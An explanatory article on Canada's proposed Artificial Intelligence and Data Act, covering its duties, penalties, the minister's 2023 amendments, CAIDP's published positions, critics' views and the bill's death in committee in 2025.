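# CAIDP's statements to Canada's House of Commons industry committee on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

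## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the committee that studied it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. It would have placed duties on companies that design, sell or run "high-impact" AI systems. It formed Part 3 of Bill C-27, a 2022 federal bill that also contained two privacy acts. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) studied the bill in 2023 and 2024. During the study, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group based in Washington, sent the committee written statements. CAIDP wanted a stronger act that started from people's fundamental rights and gave them protections they could enforce. The bill died in committee in January 2025, and AIDA never became law.

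### Bill C-27 and its committee

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, on 16 June 2022. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Library of Parliament's guide to the bill, describes its three acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the private-sector part of a privacy statute dating from 2000. A second act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under the first. The third, AIDA, was the only one that had no predecessor. The two privacy acts largely revived an earlier bill, C-11, which had died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

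On 24 April 2023, the House approved the bill at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, and sent it to INDU. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists two votes that day, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and 34 committee meetings on the bill between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024.

As the study began, Michael Walsh of the law firm Gowling WLG explained that INDU's members could examine and amend every clause but could not extend the bill's scope or alter the principle that the House had approved. They would hear witnesses first, then move to clause-by-clause study, where members vote on each clause and its amendments. Because AIDA dealt with private trade, an amendment to bring government departments under it might have been ruled out of order.

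Outsiders can address a committee by testifying or by filing a brief, a written submission of opinions and recommendations. The House of Commons of Canada's *Guide for submitting briefs to House of Commons Committees* allows any individual or organisation to file one, even without an invitation to appear. It suggests a ten-page limit and asks for recommendations that are as specific as possible, "especially suggested amendments to bills". Members receive a brief only once it is in both English and French, and the committee may decide which documents to translate and distribute. Briefs become part of the committee's public archive.

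Only a committee member can move an amendment, so an outside group that submits a brief can at best persuade a member to take up its wording. Another Washington organisation, a think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also filed comments on AIDA, on 1 March 2024. ITIF (2024) took the opposite side from CAIDP, urging legislators to proceed with caution and consider the economic consequences.

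### Whom AIDA covered

AIDA defined AI systems broadly. The law firm AHBL quotes the definition as covering any technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition listed techniques such as machine learning and neural networks, and also included "another technique".

Section 5 limited the act's duties to "regulated activities" carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade. These were designing, developing or making available an AI system, managing its operations, and handling data about human activities for those purposes. Section 3 exempted federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications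 Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. The government could add other federal or provincial bodies to that list by regulation.

The second exemption applied to products, so even a private company's facial recognition system would have fallen outside the act to the extent that the military or an intelligence agency directed its use.

### How a system came to be "high-impact"

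Most of AIDA's duties applied only to high-impact systems, which the bill defined merely as systems that met criteria "established in regulations". The cabinet would write those regulations after the bill passed. In a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca, Green MP Elizabeth May called this definition a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted AIDA, answered in part with a companion document. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy titled *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The department said it would weigh the severity of possible harms, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, the age and circumstances of those affected, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. It named some systems of interest: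 tools that screen people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, recommendation engines that influence behaviour at scale, and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving vehicles.

None of this bound the cabinet. ISED planned six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and another three months before the first regulations took effect. Parliament would therefore have voted on the act about two years before anyone knew for certain which systems it governed. ISED argued that this arrangement would keep the rules precise, up to date and compatible with foreign laws such as the European Union's AI Act. That is a fair reason for leaving detail to regulations, but a weaker one for leaving out the category on which nearly everything else in the act depended.

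### The duties, step by step

A company selling software that ranks job applicants would first have had to assess, under section 7, whether its product was high-impact against the regulations. If it was, section 8 would have required the company to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and section 9 would have required it to monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked. Under section 10, it would have had to record, in general terms, the measures and the reasons for its assessment. The duty to record reasons would have applied even if the company decided its system was not high-impact.

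Section 11 required anyone who made a high-impact system available, or managed its operation, to publish a plain-language description of it on a website, covering its use, the decisions or predictions it made and the mitigation measures in place. Section 12 required the person responsible to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The act also left the meaning of "material harm" to regulations. Section 6, on the handling of anonymised data, applied whether or not a system was high-impact.

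Two definitions limited these duties. "Harm" covered only physical or psychological injury to individuals, damage to their property, and their financial losses. Damage to a community or a democratic institution did not in itself count. "Biased output" meant output that disadvantaged a person, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex. ISED used lending to illustrate "without justification". A credit model could consider income, which often correlates with race and gender, because lenders have good reason to consider it. But the model could not amplify that correlation or use stand-ins for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness.

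### The minister and the commissioner

The act made the minister responsible for enforcement. The minister could demand a company's records (sections 13 and 14). If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken any of sections 6 to 12, or an order to produce records, the minister could require an audit at the company's expense (section 15) and then order the company to fix what the audit found (section 16). The minister's strongest power was to order a company to stop using a high-impact system or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the system posed "a serious risk of imminent harm" (section 17). The minister could also order a company to publish information, but not confidential business information (section 18), and could file these orders in the Federal Court, which made them enforceable as orders of that court (section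 20).

Section 33 would have allowed the minister to designate a senior official as the AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have held whatever powers the minister delegated, which could not include making regulations. ISED expected the office to begin with education and assistance and to take on enforcement later. It argued that keeping administration with the minister would let policy and enforcement "move together".

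Critics saw a conflict of interest in the same arrangement, because ISED also exists to promote the industry. A submission hosted by Canada Commons called it inappropriate for AI regulation to fall entirely under a department with that mandate. A witness at INDU's meeting of 7 December 2023 compared ISED to nuclear agencies that both promote and regulate, and predicted that commercial interests would win out over accountability (House of Commons of Canada, 2023). AIDA had never been in operation, so both critics were objecting to its structure. The text supports them on the essential point, since nothing in it made the commissioner independent of the minister.

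The act also gave little to people affected by AI decisions. The privacy act in the same bill included a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions (sections 62 and 63) and a right to sue for damages once the Privacy Commissioner or the tribunal had found a breach (section 107), but AIDA included neither. A job applicant whom the ranking software wrongly rejected could read the general description on the company's website but would have to rely on the minister to act.

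### The penalties

AIDA had two tiers of offence. Section 30 covered breaches of the duties in sections 6 to 12, along with obstructing or misleading the minister or an independent auditor. Sections 38 and 39 created graver crimes, which applied to any AI system, high-impact or not:

- possessing personal information for use in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from an offence;
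- making a system available, without lawful excuse, while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that likelihood, where the harm then occurred;
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, where the loss then occurred.

For a company, each maximum fine was the greater of a fixed sum and a share of its gross global revenue in the year before sentencing. The maximum also depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, which is used for more serious cases, or by the simpler summary procedure. The last two columns below apply the formulas in Charland and colleagues to a large firm and a smaller one.

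| Offence | Procedure | Ceiling: the greater of | Firm with C$1 billion revenue | Firm with C$100 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 30 | Indictment | C$10 million or 3% | C$30 million | C$10 million |
| Section 30 | Summary | C$5 million or 2% | C$20 million | C$5 million |
| Sections 38 and 39 | Indictment | C$25 million or 5% | C$50 million | C$25 million |
| Sections 38 and 39 | Summary | C$20 million or 4% | C$40 million | C$20 million |

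For the billion-dollar firm, the percentage set the maximum fine in every case. The fixed sum set it for firms with revenue below about C$333 million for a section 30 offence on indictment, and below C$500 million for the more serious crimes, so the smaller firm in the table could in theory be fined a quarter of a year's revenue. A court could impose these fines only after a conviction, and due diligence was a defence to a section 30 charge if the company could prove it. Individuals convicted of the more serious crimes on indictment faced up to five years less a day in prison. Section 29 also allowed for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, but left the amounts and the list of violations to regulations.

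### CAIDP and the standards it applies

CAIDP is a non-profit incorporated in Washington. CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists Marc Rotenberg as executive director, Merve Hickok as president and policy director, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford among the board members. The group trains people in AI policy and publishes *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a yearly index that assesses countries' AI policies and practices. It also writes to governments routinely, sometimes in answer to a call for comments and sometimes unprompted. Besides its letter to the Canadian committee, it has issued statements concerning the European Union's AI Act, the G7, and the governments of Colombia, India and Lesotho, which it lists on its website.

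CAIDP judges laws against a small set of international texts. The oldest is The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which civil society advocates released in Brussels on 23 October. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the guidelines, which have no legal force. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* reports that Rotenberg presented their aims at the launch, so CAIDP is not neutral about them.

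The Universal Guidelines for AI consist of twelve principles. Two give individuals the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including its factors and logic, and to have a person make the final determination. Eight place obligations on institutions. They must disclose who is responsible for a system, evaluate it before deployment, and shut it down if human control of it is no longer possible. They must also ensure fairness, accuracy, data quality, public safety, and cybersecurity. The remaining two principles prohibit secret profiling and bar national governments from general-purpose scoring of their citizens.

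AIDA overlapped with the guidelines' obligations on fairness and assessment but departed from them on individual rights. A general description on a website does not tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and nothing in the act entitled them to a human decision. ISED listed human oversight among the principles that would guide the later regulations, but as a matter of how companies design their systems. The act could not include a counterpart to the guidelines' ban on government scoring because it exempted the government.

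The other main standard is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Canada took part in the two years of negotiation as a non-member. The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, so the text was still a draft when INDU began its hearings. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out the main terms. Parties must assess and mitigate the risks of AI systems, consider bans on uses incompatible with human rights, provide legal remedies for victims of violations and establish independent oversight. The convention covers public authorities in full. For private companies, each party may apply the treaty's provisions directly or take other measures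 to the same end.

CAIDP did not get everything it wanted from the treaty. In January 2023, it and three other groups protested against the exclusion of civil society organisations from the drafting group. That September, civil society groups warned that an exemption for national security could aid authoritarian governments. The final text excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty still requires more of governments than AIDA did on public-sector use, remedies and independent oversight.

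Canada signed the convention on 11 February 2025, a month after Bill C-27 died, but the signature does not yet bind Canada. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

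## What CAIDP asked the committee to change

The full text of CAIDP's statements to the industry committee was not available. No source found so far confirms that CAIDP sent them, let alone how many there were, when it sent them, who signed them or which clauses they sought to change.

None of the dated entries on CAIDP's web page of statements names INDU or AIDA, though they include several submissions to US Senate committees in 2023 and 2024 and three to the British privacy regulator in 2024. This is weak evidence that CAIDP never wrote to the committee, because the page also introduces a separate list of governments the group has advised. INDU's own archive would be a better guide. The committee had published the briefs it received by 5 April 2024 (Sookman, 2024, *Understanding Bill C-27 from the INDU Committee review*), but they have not yet been searched for CAIDP's name.

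The date of any brief would affect how to read it. Before 28 November 2023, when the minister sent INDU his amendments, an outside group could comment only on the bill as introduced and on the changes he had outlined. A request made after that might have repeated something the government had already offered. The Hill Times' *AI bill 'democratically illegitimate' and litigation 'likely' without proper consultations* gives the deadlines as 1 March 2024 for briefs and 14 March for members' proposed amendments. A group that filed on the last day would have had less than two weeks to persuade a member to propose its changes.

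### CAIDP's general positions

CAIDP published views on the issues that AIDA raised, though not as amendments to the bill. When negotiators finished the text of the Council of Europe treaty, CAIDP expressed disappointment that the treaty did not fully cover AI systems in the private sector, and concern about its exemptions for security and defence. AIDA regulated private companies, but it also had a security exemption. CAIDP could reasonably be expected to object to that exemption, but its comments on the treaty don't show that it asked the committee to change it.

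CAIDP gave a fuller list of recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), the edition of its yearly index released that April, three months after Bill C-27 died. Addressing governments in general, it recommended human oversight throughout a system's life, an obligation to terminate systems, liability rules, transparency that includes the ability to contest adverse outcomes, and bans on AI systems that undermine human rights. The same edition ranked Canada among the top five of the 80 countries it covered, although Canada had no AI act.

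In early 2024, separately from any statement to INDU, CAIDP publicised a campaign about Canada's position in the treaty negotiations, under the title *Canada must safeguard human rights from AI risks*. Civil society leaders in Canada wanted the government to commit to protecting human rights from AI harms "no matter the source", and warned that a "hollowed-out Convention" would do little for people subject to powerful AI systems.

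### A résumé-screening tool under the bill

Suppose an employer uses software that scores applicants lower for gaps in their work history, and many of the women who apply have gaps because they took parental leave. Suppose also that the regulations under AIDA as introduced classified the software as high-impact.

The company responsible for the tool could have argued that the lower scores were justified, and therefore not biased output, if, for example, an unbroken work history predicted job performance. The minister could still have required an audit and then a correction if there were grounds to believe that the company had neglected its duties.

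Stopping the tool would have been harder because the minister would have needed grounds to believe that there was a serious risk of imminent psychological injury, financial loss or another listed harm. The bill defined harm separately from biased output, so discrimination alone would not have been enough.

There is no documented CAIDP version of the bill. Its 2025 recommendations suggest that such a version might have included an ability to contest adverse outcomes, which would have given the applicant a role that AIDA left to the minister. But the recommendations do not specify who would hear the challenge, what the employer would have to disclose, or whether the applicant could claim damages, and an amendment would have needed those details.

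### The case for caution

Industry groups and their allies doubted that Canada should regulate quickly or on the government's proposed terms. ITIF's main concern in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024) was that Canada develops AI well but uses little of it. ITIF cited a 2023 Statistics Canada report that only 3.1 percent of Canadian businesses had adopted AI, and argued that wider adoption could help with weak productivity and slow growth in GDP per person.

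The figure supports ITIF's claim about adoption better than it supports a case against regulation. AIDA was not in force, so its duties could not have held businesses back, and businesses cited low expected returns and difficulty recruiting skilled staff. New compliance costs could still have made a doubtful investment look worse, but how much worse would have depended largely on which systems the regulations covered.

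Academic critics also started from Canada's strength in AI but reached the opposite conclusion. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) argued in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* that Canada had invested in developing AI without a comparable effort to regulate it. Both descriptions can be true, since a country can have strong laboratories, few business users and weak rules at once. The two positions differ on whether Parliament should have dealt first with the shortage of business users or the weak rules.

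The Canadian Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill refined. In a letter of 13 February, *Recommendation for further AIDA consultations with industry* (2024), it told INDU's chair that its members had significant concerns and asked for more consultation, partly to make the act work alongside other countries' rules. INDU held its last scheduled meeting with witnesses the next day. On 1 March the Chamber (2024) sent the committee further feedback on the minister's amendments, on behalf of members in finance, telecommunications, retail, manufacturing and other sectors.

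Compatibility with foreign law was a sound aim for companies that sell across borders, but it did not necessarily require lighter rules. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, compared AIDA with the European Union's AI Act and concluded that Canada should follow Europe by making AIDA more prescriptive. A company already preparing for the European rules might have found a more detailed Canadian act easier to work with than one that left its central category to be defined in later regulations.

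### The calls to start again

Many Canadian civil society groups thought amendments could not rescue the bill. On 14 December 2023, more than 25 organisations, experts and academics asked INDU to recommend a full public consultation and a substantial redraft. In *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023), hosted by the Canadian digital rights group OpenMedia, the signatories added that ISED should not lead the consultation alone because its process so far had been heavily biased. As a first step, they wanted Parliament to split AIDA from the two privacy acts and study it separately, according to OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023). By then, the minister had published 38 pages of proposed amendments midway through the hearings.

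A second letter, *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back* (2024), followed on 24 April 2024, this time to the minister. Its signatories wrote that their concerns had only grown during a "hasty, confusing, and rushed study" at INDU. Whether CAIDP signed either letter is unconfirmed.

The Chamber and the civil society groups both asked for more consultation, but they disagreed about who had been left out. The Chamber wanted further talks with industry. The civil society signatories believed industry had already had too much influence, and wanted the wider public consulted before the text was final.

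The advocates' case was strongest on ISED's conflict of interest. In a separate joint letter hosted by OpenMedia, signatories cited the OECD's 2014 principles for regulatory policy, which warn that a regulator also charged with developing an industry may do either job less well and lose public confidence, and applied the warning to the AI and Data Commissioner. An amendment moving the commissioner outside the department could have fixed that problem, but consultation alone could not.

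Sending the whole act back would have delayed even the limited duties that AIDA placed on companies. In a package of priority recommendations hosted by OpenMedia, some of the advocates called AIDA "a fundamentally broken piece of legislation" and repeated that it should go back for consultation, but they also offered amendments in case INDU went ahead anyway.

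## The government's amendments, the bill's death and what followed

Minister Champagne sent INDU the full text of his amendments to AIDA on 28 November 2023. He had told the committee on 26 September that the government would consider changes, and two days later its members adopted a motion calling for the drafts. The package, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, also included a guide to the amendments. In the covering letter, Champagne wrote that people had asked for clarity more consistently than for anything else. He also urged the committee to pass the act soon, saying that failure would leave AI systems unregulated in Canada "for many more years".

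### Seven classes of high-impact system

The amendments moved the definition of a high-impact system from future regulations into a schedule to the act. A system would count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within one of seven classes:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide a service to a person, at what cost and with what priority;
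- the use of biometric data to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- the moderation or ranking of content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that another law already covered;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- law enforcement by peace officers.

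The list did not include self-driving vehicles, which ISED had named in its companion document. The cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation. It would first have had to consider how severe the effects on people and society might be, including effects on rights under human rights treaties Canada had joined, and whether another law already covered the matter.

The high-impact classes for courts and police would have bound the companies that supplied those institutions. Section 3 would still have exempted government institutions and products under the direction of the military and the intelligence agencies. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police could therefore have written its own facial recognition software without having any duties under the act, while a company selling it the same software would have had to meet all the duties for high-impact systems. ISED's reason for exempting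 government institutions was that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions already bound the federal government.

The amendments did not change the definition of harm either, according to a marked-up copy of the act in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to AIDA* (2023). A company would have had to assess a high-impact system's "adverse impacts", which could include damage to a community. But it would have had to mitigate only the risks of harm and biased output, both of which AIDA defined in terms of individuals.

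### Duties for general-purpose systems

Champagne introduced Bill C-27 five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the original AIDA had no separate rules for systems with many uses. The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not considered.

Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, set up measures against the risks, test those measures and include features for human oversight. It would also have had to describe the system's capabilities, limits and risks in plain language. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software. ISED chose that standard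 because watermarking, the method it had in mind, was still "a work in progress".

A qualified third party would then have had to assess whether the company had complied. The amendments did not require such an assessment for high-impact systems. A company would therefore have needed an outside assessment before releasing a general chatbot, but not before releasing a tool built only to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

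Companies that ran general-purpose systems would also have had to monitor them, since users were bound to find untested uses. If a company confirmed that its system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm did not work, it would have had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and suspend the system until it had better safeguards.

One new duty would have applied to every kind of AI system. If a person could reasonably mistake a system for a human, the company running it would have had to make sure the system promptly identified itself as AI.

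### Duties along the supply chain

AI developers had objected that the original bill might hold them responsible for what happened after they sold a product. The amendments dropped the bill's single "person responsible" and gave separate duties to those who develop a model, those who make a system available and those who run it.

The schedule would have made the résumé-screening software, for example, high-impact from the start. A developer that supplied its underlying model would have had to take measures on training data and biased output, and write a model card, which describes the model for companies that build on it. The software vendor would have had to assess foreseeable effects, test its safeguards, make sure the product worked reliably, include features for human oversight and supply a manual. An employer that ran the software itself would have had to put people in charge of overseeing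 it, allow users to give feedback and publish a description of how it used the software. If the employer had reason to believe that the vendor had skipped a step, it would have had to make sure the step was done. Vendor and employer would each have needed a written accountability framework setting out staff roles, training and risk policies.

Applicants gained much less. The "users" who could give feedback were probably the recruiters, and AIDA still gave rejected applicants no explanation, human review or right to sue. The amendments did add one way to stop a discriminatory tool. Under the new section 16, the minister could order a company to withdraw a system if the company could not be brought into compliance, and the minister did not have to show a risk of imminent harm.

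### The commissioner's powers

ISED acknowledged the complaint that it would both promote and police the industry. In response, it proposed giving the commissioner, by statute, the investigative powers the original bill had given the minister. The commissioner could have demanded a company's accountability framework, reviewed its judgment about whether a system was high-impact, and ordered or conducted an audit. During an audit, the commissioner could have entered business premises, copied data and tested systems. The commissioner would also have published an annual report, exchanged information with other regulators and helped them with AI matters.

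The minister could have asked for an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This was a real protection against political direction, though the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix or stop a system. Under the amendments, the minister would also have exercised the commissioner's powers if nobody held the post, so a minister could have kept those powers by leaving it vacant.

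### Reactions to the amendments

Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who had testified before INDU, published one of the most detailed criticisms. He called the factors for adding new classes a significant improvement, but thought the seven initial classes were far too broad because a system could fall into one without posing any risk of harm. The wording supports his criticism, since software that chose which employees attended a training course would have been high-impact, as would software that chose which employees to dismiss. ISED promised in its guide that low-risk uses would need little mitigation, but Sookman pointed out that the guide had no legal force.

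He also objected that Parliament would still leave the main decisions to the government. Six of the eight requirements that section 10 set for the period before a high-impact system's release depended directly on regulations that did not yet exist. The amendments therefore settled which systems the act covered but left open much of what companies would have to do.

Like the civil society groups that wanted AIDA redrafted, Sookman found that the amendments did nothing to make the commissioner's office independent of ISED. But he proposed a different remedy, which was for existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields. The Canadian Human Rights Commission, for example, would deal with discrimination. AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit that campaigns for safe AI, considered the amendments a good step.

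### How the amendments compare with CAIDP's positions

There is no text of a CAIDP statement to INDU to go by, so the amendments can be compared only with positions that CAIDP published elsewhere. CAIDP had taken a position on biometric surveillance well before the amendments. In March 2021 it supported a European citizens' initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance, and in October 2022 it was urging support for a ban on facial surveillance and other forms of mass biometric identification. The other positions in the table come from its 2024 comments on the Council of Europe treaty and its April 2025 index.

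| CAIDP's position | Published before or after the amendments | What the amendments did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban mass biometric identification | Before | Made biometric identification a high-impact use | Not met |
| Limit exemptions for security and defence | After | Left section 3 as it was | Not met |
| Require human oversight throughout a system's life | After | Required oversight features before release and human overseers in operation | Largely met |
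| Oblige institutions to terminate systems | After | Required companies to suspend a system after serious harm; let the minister order withdrawal | Met in part |
| Provide transparency and a way to contest adverse outcomes | After | Required more disclosure but gave no way to contest | Met in part |
| Set liability rules | After | Added no right to compensation | Not met |
| Ban systems that undermine human rights | After | Banned no use of AI | Not met |

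The government's amendments matched CAIDP's positions most closely on companies' obligations and least on bans and remedies. They would have regulated dangerous uses of AI and left enforcement to officials, while CAIDP wanted to ban some uses and let the people affected seek remedies themselves.

The overlap is not evidence that CAIDP influenced the amendments. The dates in the table do not rule out influence, because CAIDP may have held a view before publishing it in these documents, and the Universal Guidelines had called for human decisions and the termination of unsafe systems as early as 2018. But ISED named other models for its changes. It took its new definition of AI largely from the OECD and said that several of the new duties would bring AIDA closer to the European Union's AI Act. CAIDP follows both bodies closely, so CAIDP and ISED could easily have reached similar positions from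 the same texts.

### The committee stalls

INDU never voted on the minister's amendments to AIDA. They all concerned clause 39 of the bill or its accompanying schedule, and the committee was still on clause 2, which contained the main privacy act, when it last discussed the bill on 26 September 2024.

The obstacle was the proposed privacy tribunal, which the government wanted to keep. An amendment from Conservative Ryan Williams would have removed it and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. On 23 September, according to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024), the members agreed to set the bill aside after that week, study credit card practices for two weeks, and return to the bill on 21 October. Liberal Ryan Turnbull, who moved the plan, had proposed that no other study interrupt the bill after its return, but Conservative Rick Perkins had the words "unless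 otherwise determined by the committee" added.

Each side blamed the other for the delay. On 25 September, Champagne told reporters that the opposition parties had spent more than a year doing everything possible to slow the bill. At the committee's meeting the next day, Perkins moved that it ask Champagne to stop a Liberal filibuster, which Perkins said had taken up five of the ten meetings on clause-by-clause study. His motion also blamed the minister for leaving the bill waiting for a year before second reading, though the House had finished second reading a little over ten months after Champagne introduced the bill.

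openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology* gives the members' replies. Turnbull admitted to an "impasse" over the tribunal but denied a filibuster, saying that members of all parties had been questioning officials. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party, who belonged to neither of the two larger parties, said that the government side had been delaying. Perkins withdrew his motion after Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois suggested a letter asking the minister to be more careful in public.

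The committee's vote count supports Masse's account. According to the House of Commons minutes, the three opposition parties had outvoted the Liberals six to five on another matter earlier in the same meeting. The Liberals would have lost the tribunal vote if the opposition had stayed united, so they had a reason to keep talking. The Conservatives used up time as well. Perkins also moved that day for a study of electric vehicle subsidies, and members debated and defeated that motion before they reached his complaint about delay.

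Masse doubted that the AI part could pass even if the committee reached it, because he thought there was probably too little time to get it through the Senate before that Parliament ended. He wanted to save the privacy measures that the parties might agree on.

The committee did not return to the bill as planned. House of Commons minutes show that it heard witnesses on credit cards instead on 21 October. openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee* lists 13 meetings from that date to 12 December, the last meeting of the year. Parliament's page for Bill C-27 does not include any of them in its list of meetings on the bill.

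### Prorogation

On 6 January 2025, Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament on the advice of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who announced the same day that he would resign. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and any government bill that has not received royal assent dies with it. Bill C-27 died in committee, where the House had sent it in April 2023, and openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists its last status as "In committee".

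INDU still had to finish reviewing the bill's clauses and report to the House, which would then have considered the committee's changes and held a third-reading vote. The bill would also have needed readings and committee study in the Senate before royal assent.

The bill had died in January, but the House could have agreed to revive it in the new session at the stage it had reached. That chance ended when Mark Carney, who had succeeded Trudeau, called an election on 23 March, the day before members were due back, and Parliament dissolved. This may be why some accounts give the dissolution as the cause of the bill's death. None of Champagne's amendments had become part of AIDA, so its final text was the one he had introduced in June 2022.

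### Canadian AI policy in 2025 and 2026

The government has since given up on a single AI act. Its national strategy, *AI for All*, published in June 2026, relies on several laws instead. *Think Twice*, a critical guide to AI from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, reports that the strategy acknowledges public scepticism but concludes that Canadians "need to trust in its promise". In 2023, Champagne had presented trust as a reason to legislate, warning that without AIDA people would find it hard to believe companies were managing AI properly.

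Bill C-36, the proposed Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, revives privacy reform. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) objects that it would weaken the Privacy Commissioner's role, which was also at issue in the dispute over the tribunal. CCLA's *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* acknowledges some new privacy protections but finds no effective protections against AI systems and no oversight of police use of data held by private companies. If that reading is right, the bill does little to carry out CAIDP's recommendations on AI.

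INDU has since returned to the subject of AI without a bill before it. On 23 March 2026 it heard from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political scientist Colin Bennett and the law professor Michael Geist. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) describes INDU as one of several House and Senate committees examining AI. AI Governance and Safety Canada has also appeared before INDU in the new Parliament. Its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, mentioned the group's earlier submission on AIDA, according to the House of Commons transcript.

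The Council of Europe convention is the issue on which Canada has moved closest to CAIDP's position. CAIDP campaigns globally for governments to sign and ratify it. In October 2024, a month after the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had signed, Hemmadi (2024) reported in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that Canada was still considering whether to sign. Foreign minister Mélanie Joly announced Canada's signature on 11 February 2025 in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

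Canada had not ratified the convention by October 2026. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has urged member states and observer states such as Canada to ratify it. AIDA might have helped Canada meet the convention's terms on private companies.

None of CAIDP's dated statements up to September 2025 is addressed to Canada alone. On 2 June 2025, it published recommendations on AI policy for democratic nations, ahead of the G7 summit that Canada hosted in Alberta that month. CAIDP's executive director has also presented its work to a Canadian audience, in slides on the website of Western University's Ivey Business School in Ontario (Rotenberg, 2026). Rotenberg counts Canada among 45 countries that have signed or ratified the convention. The Dutch treaty database lists 21 signatories, probably because it counts the European Union once, while Rotenberg counts each member state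 separately.
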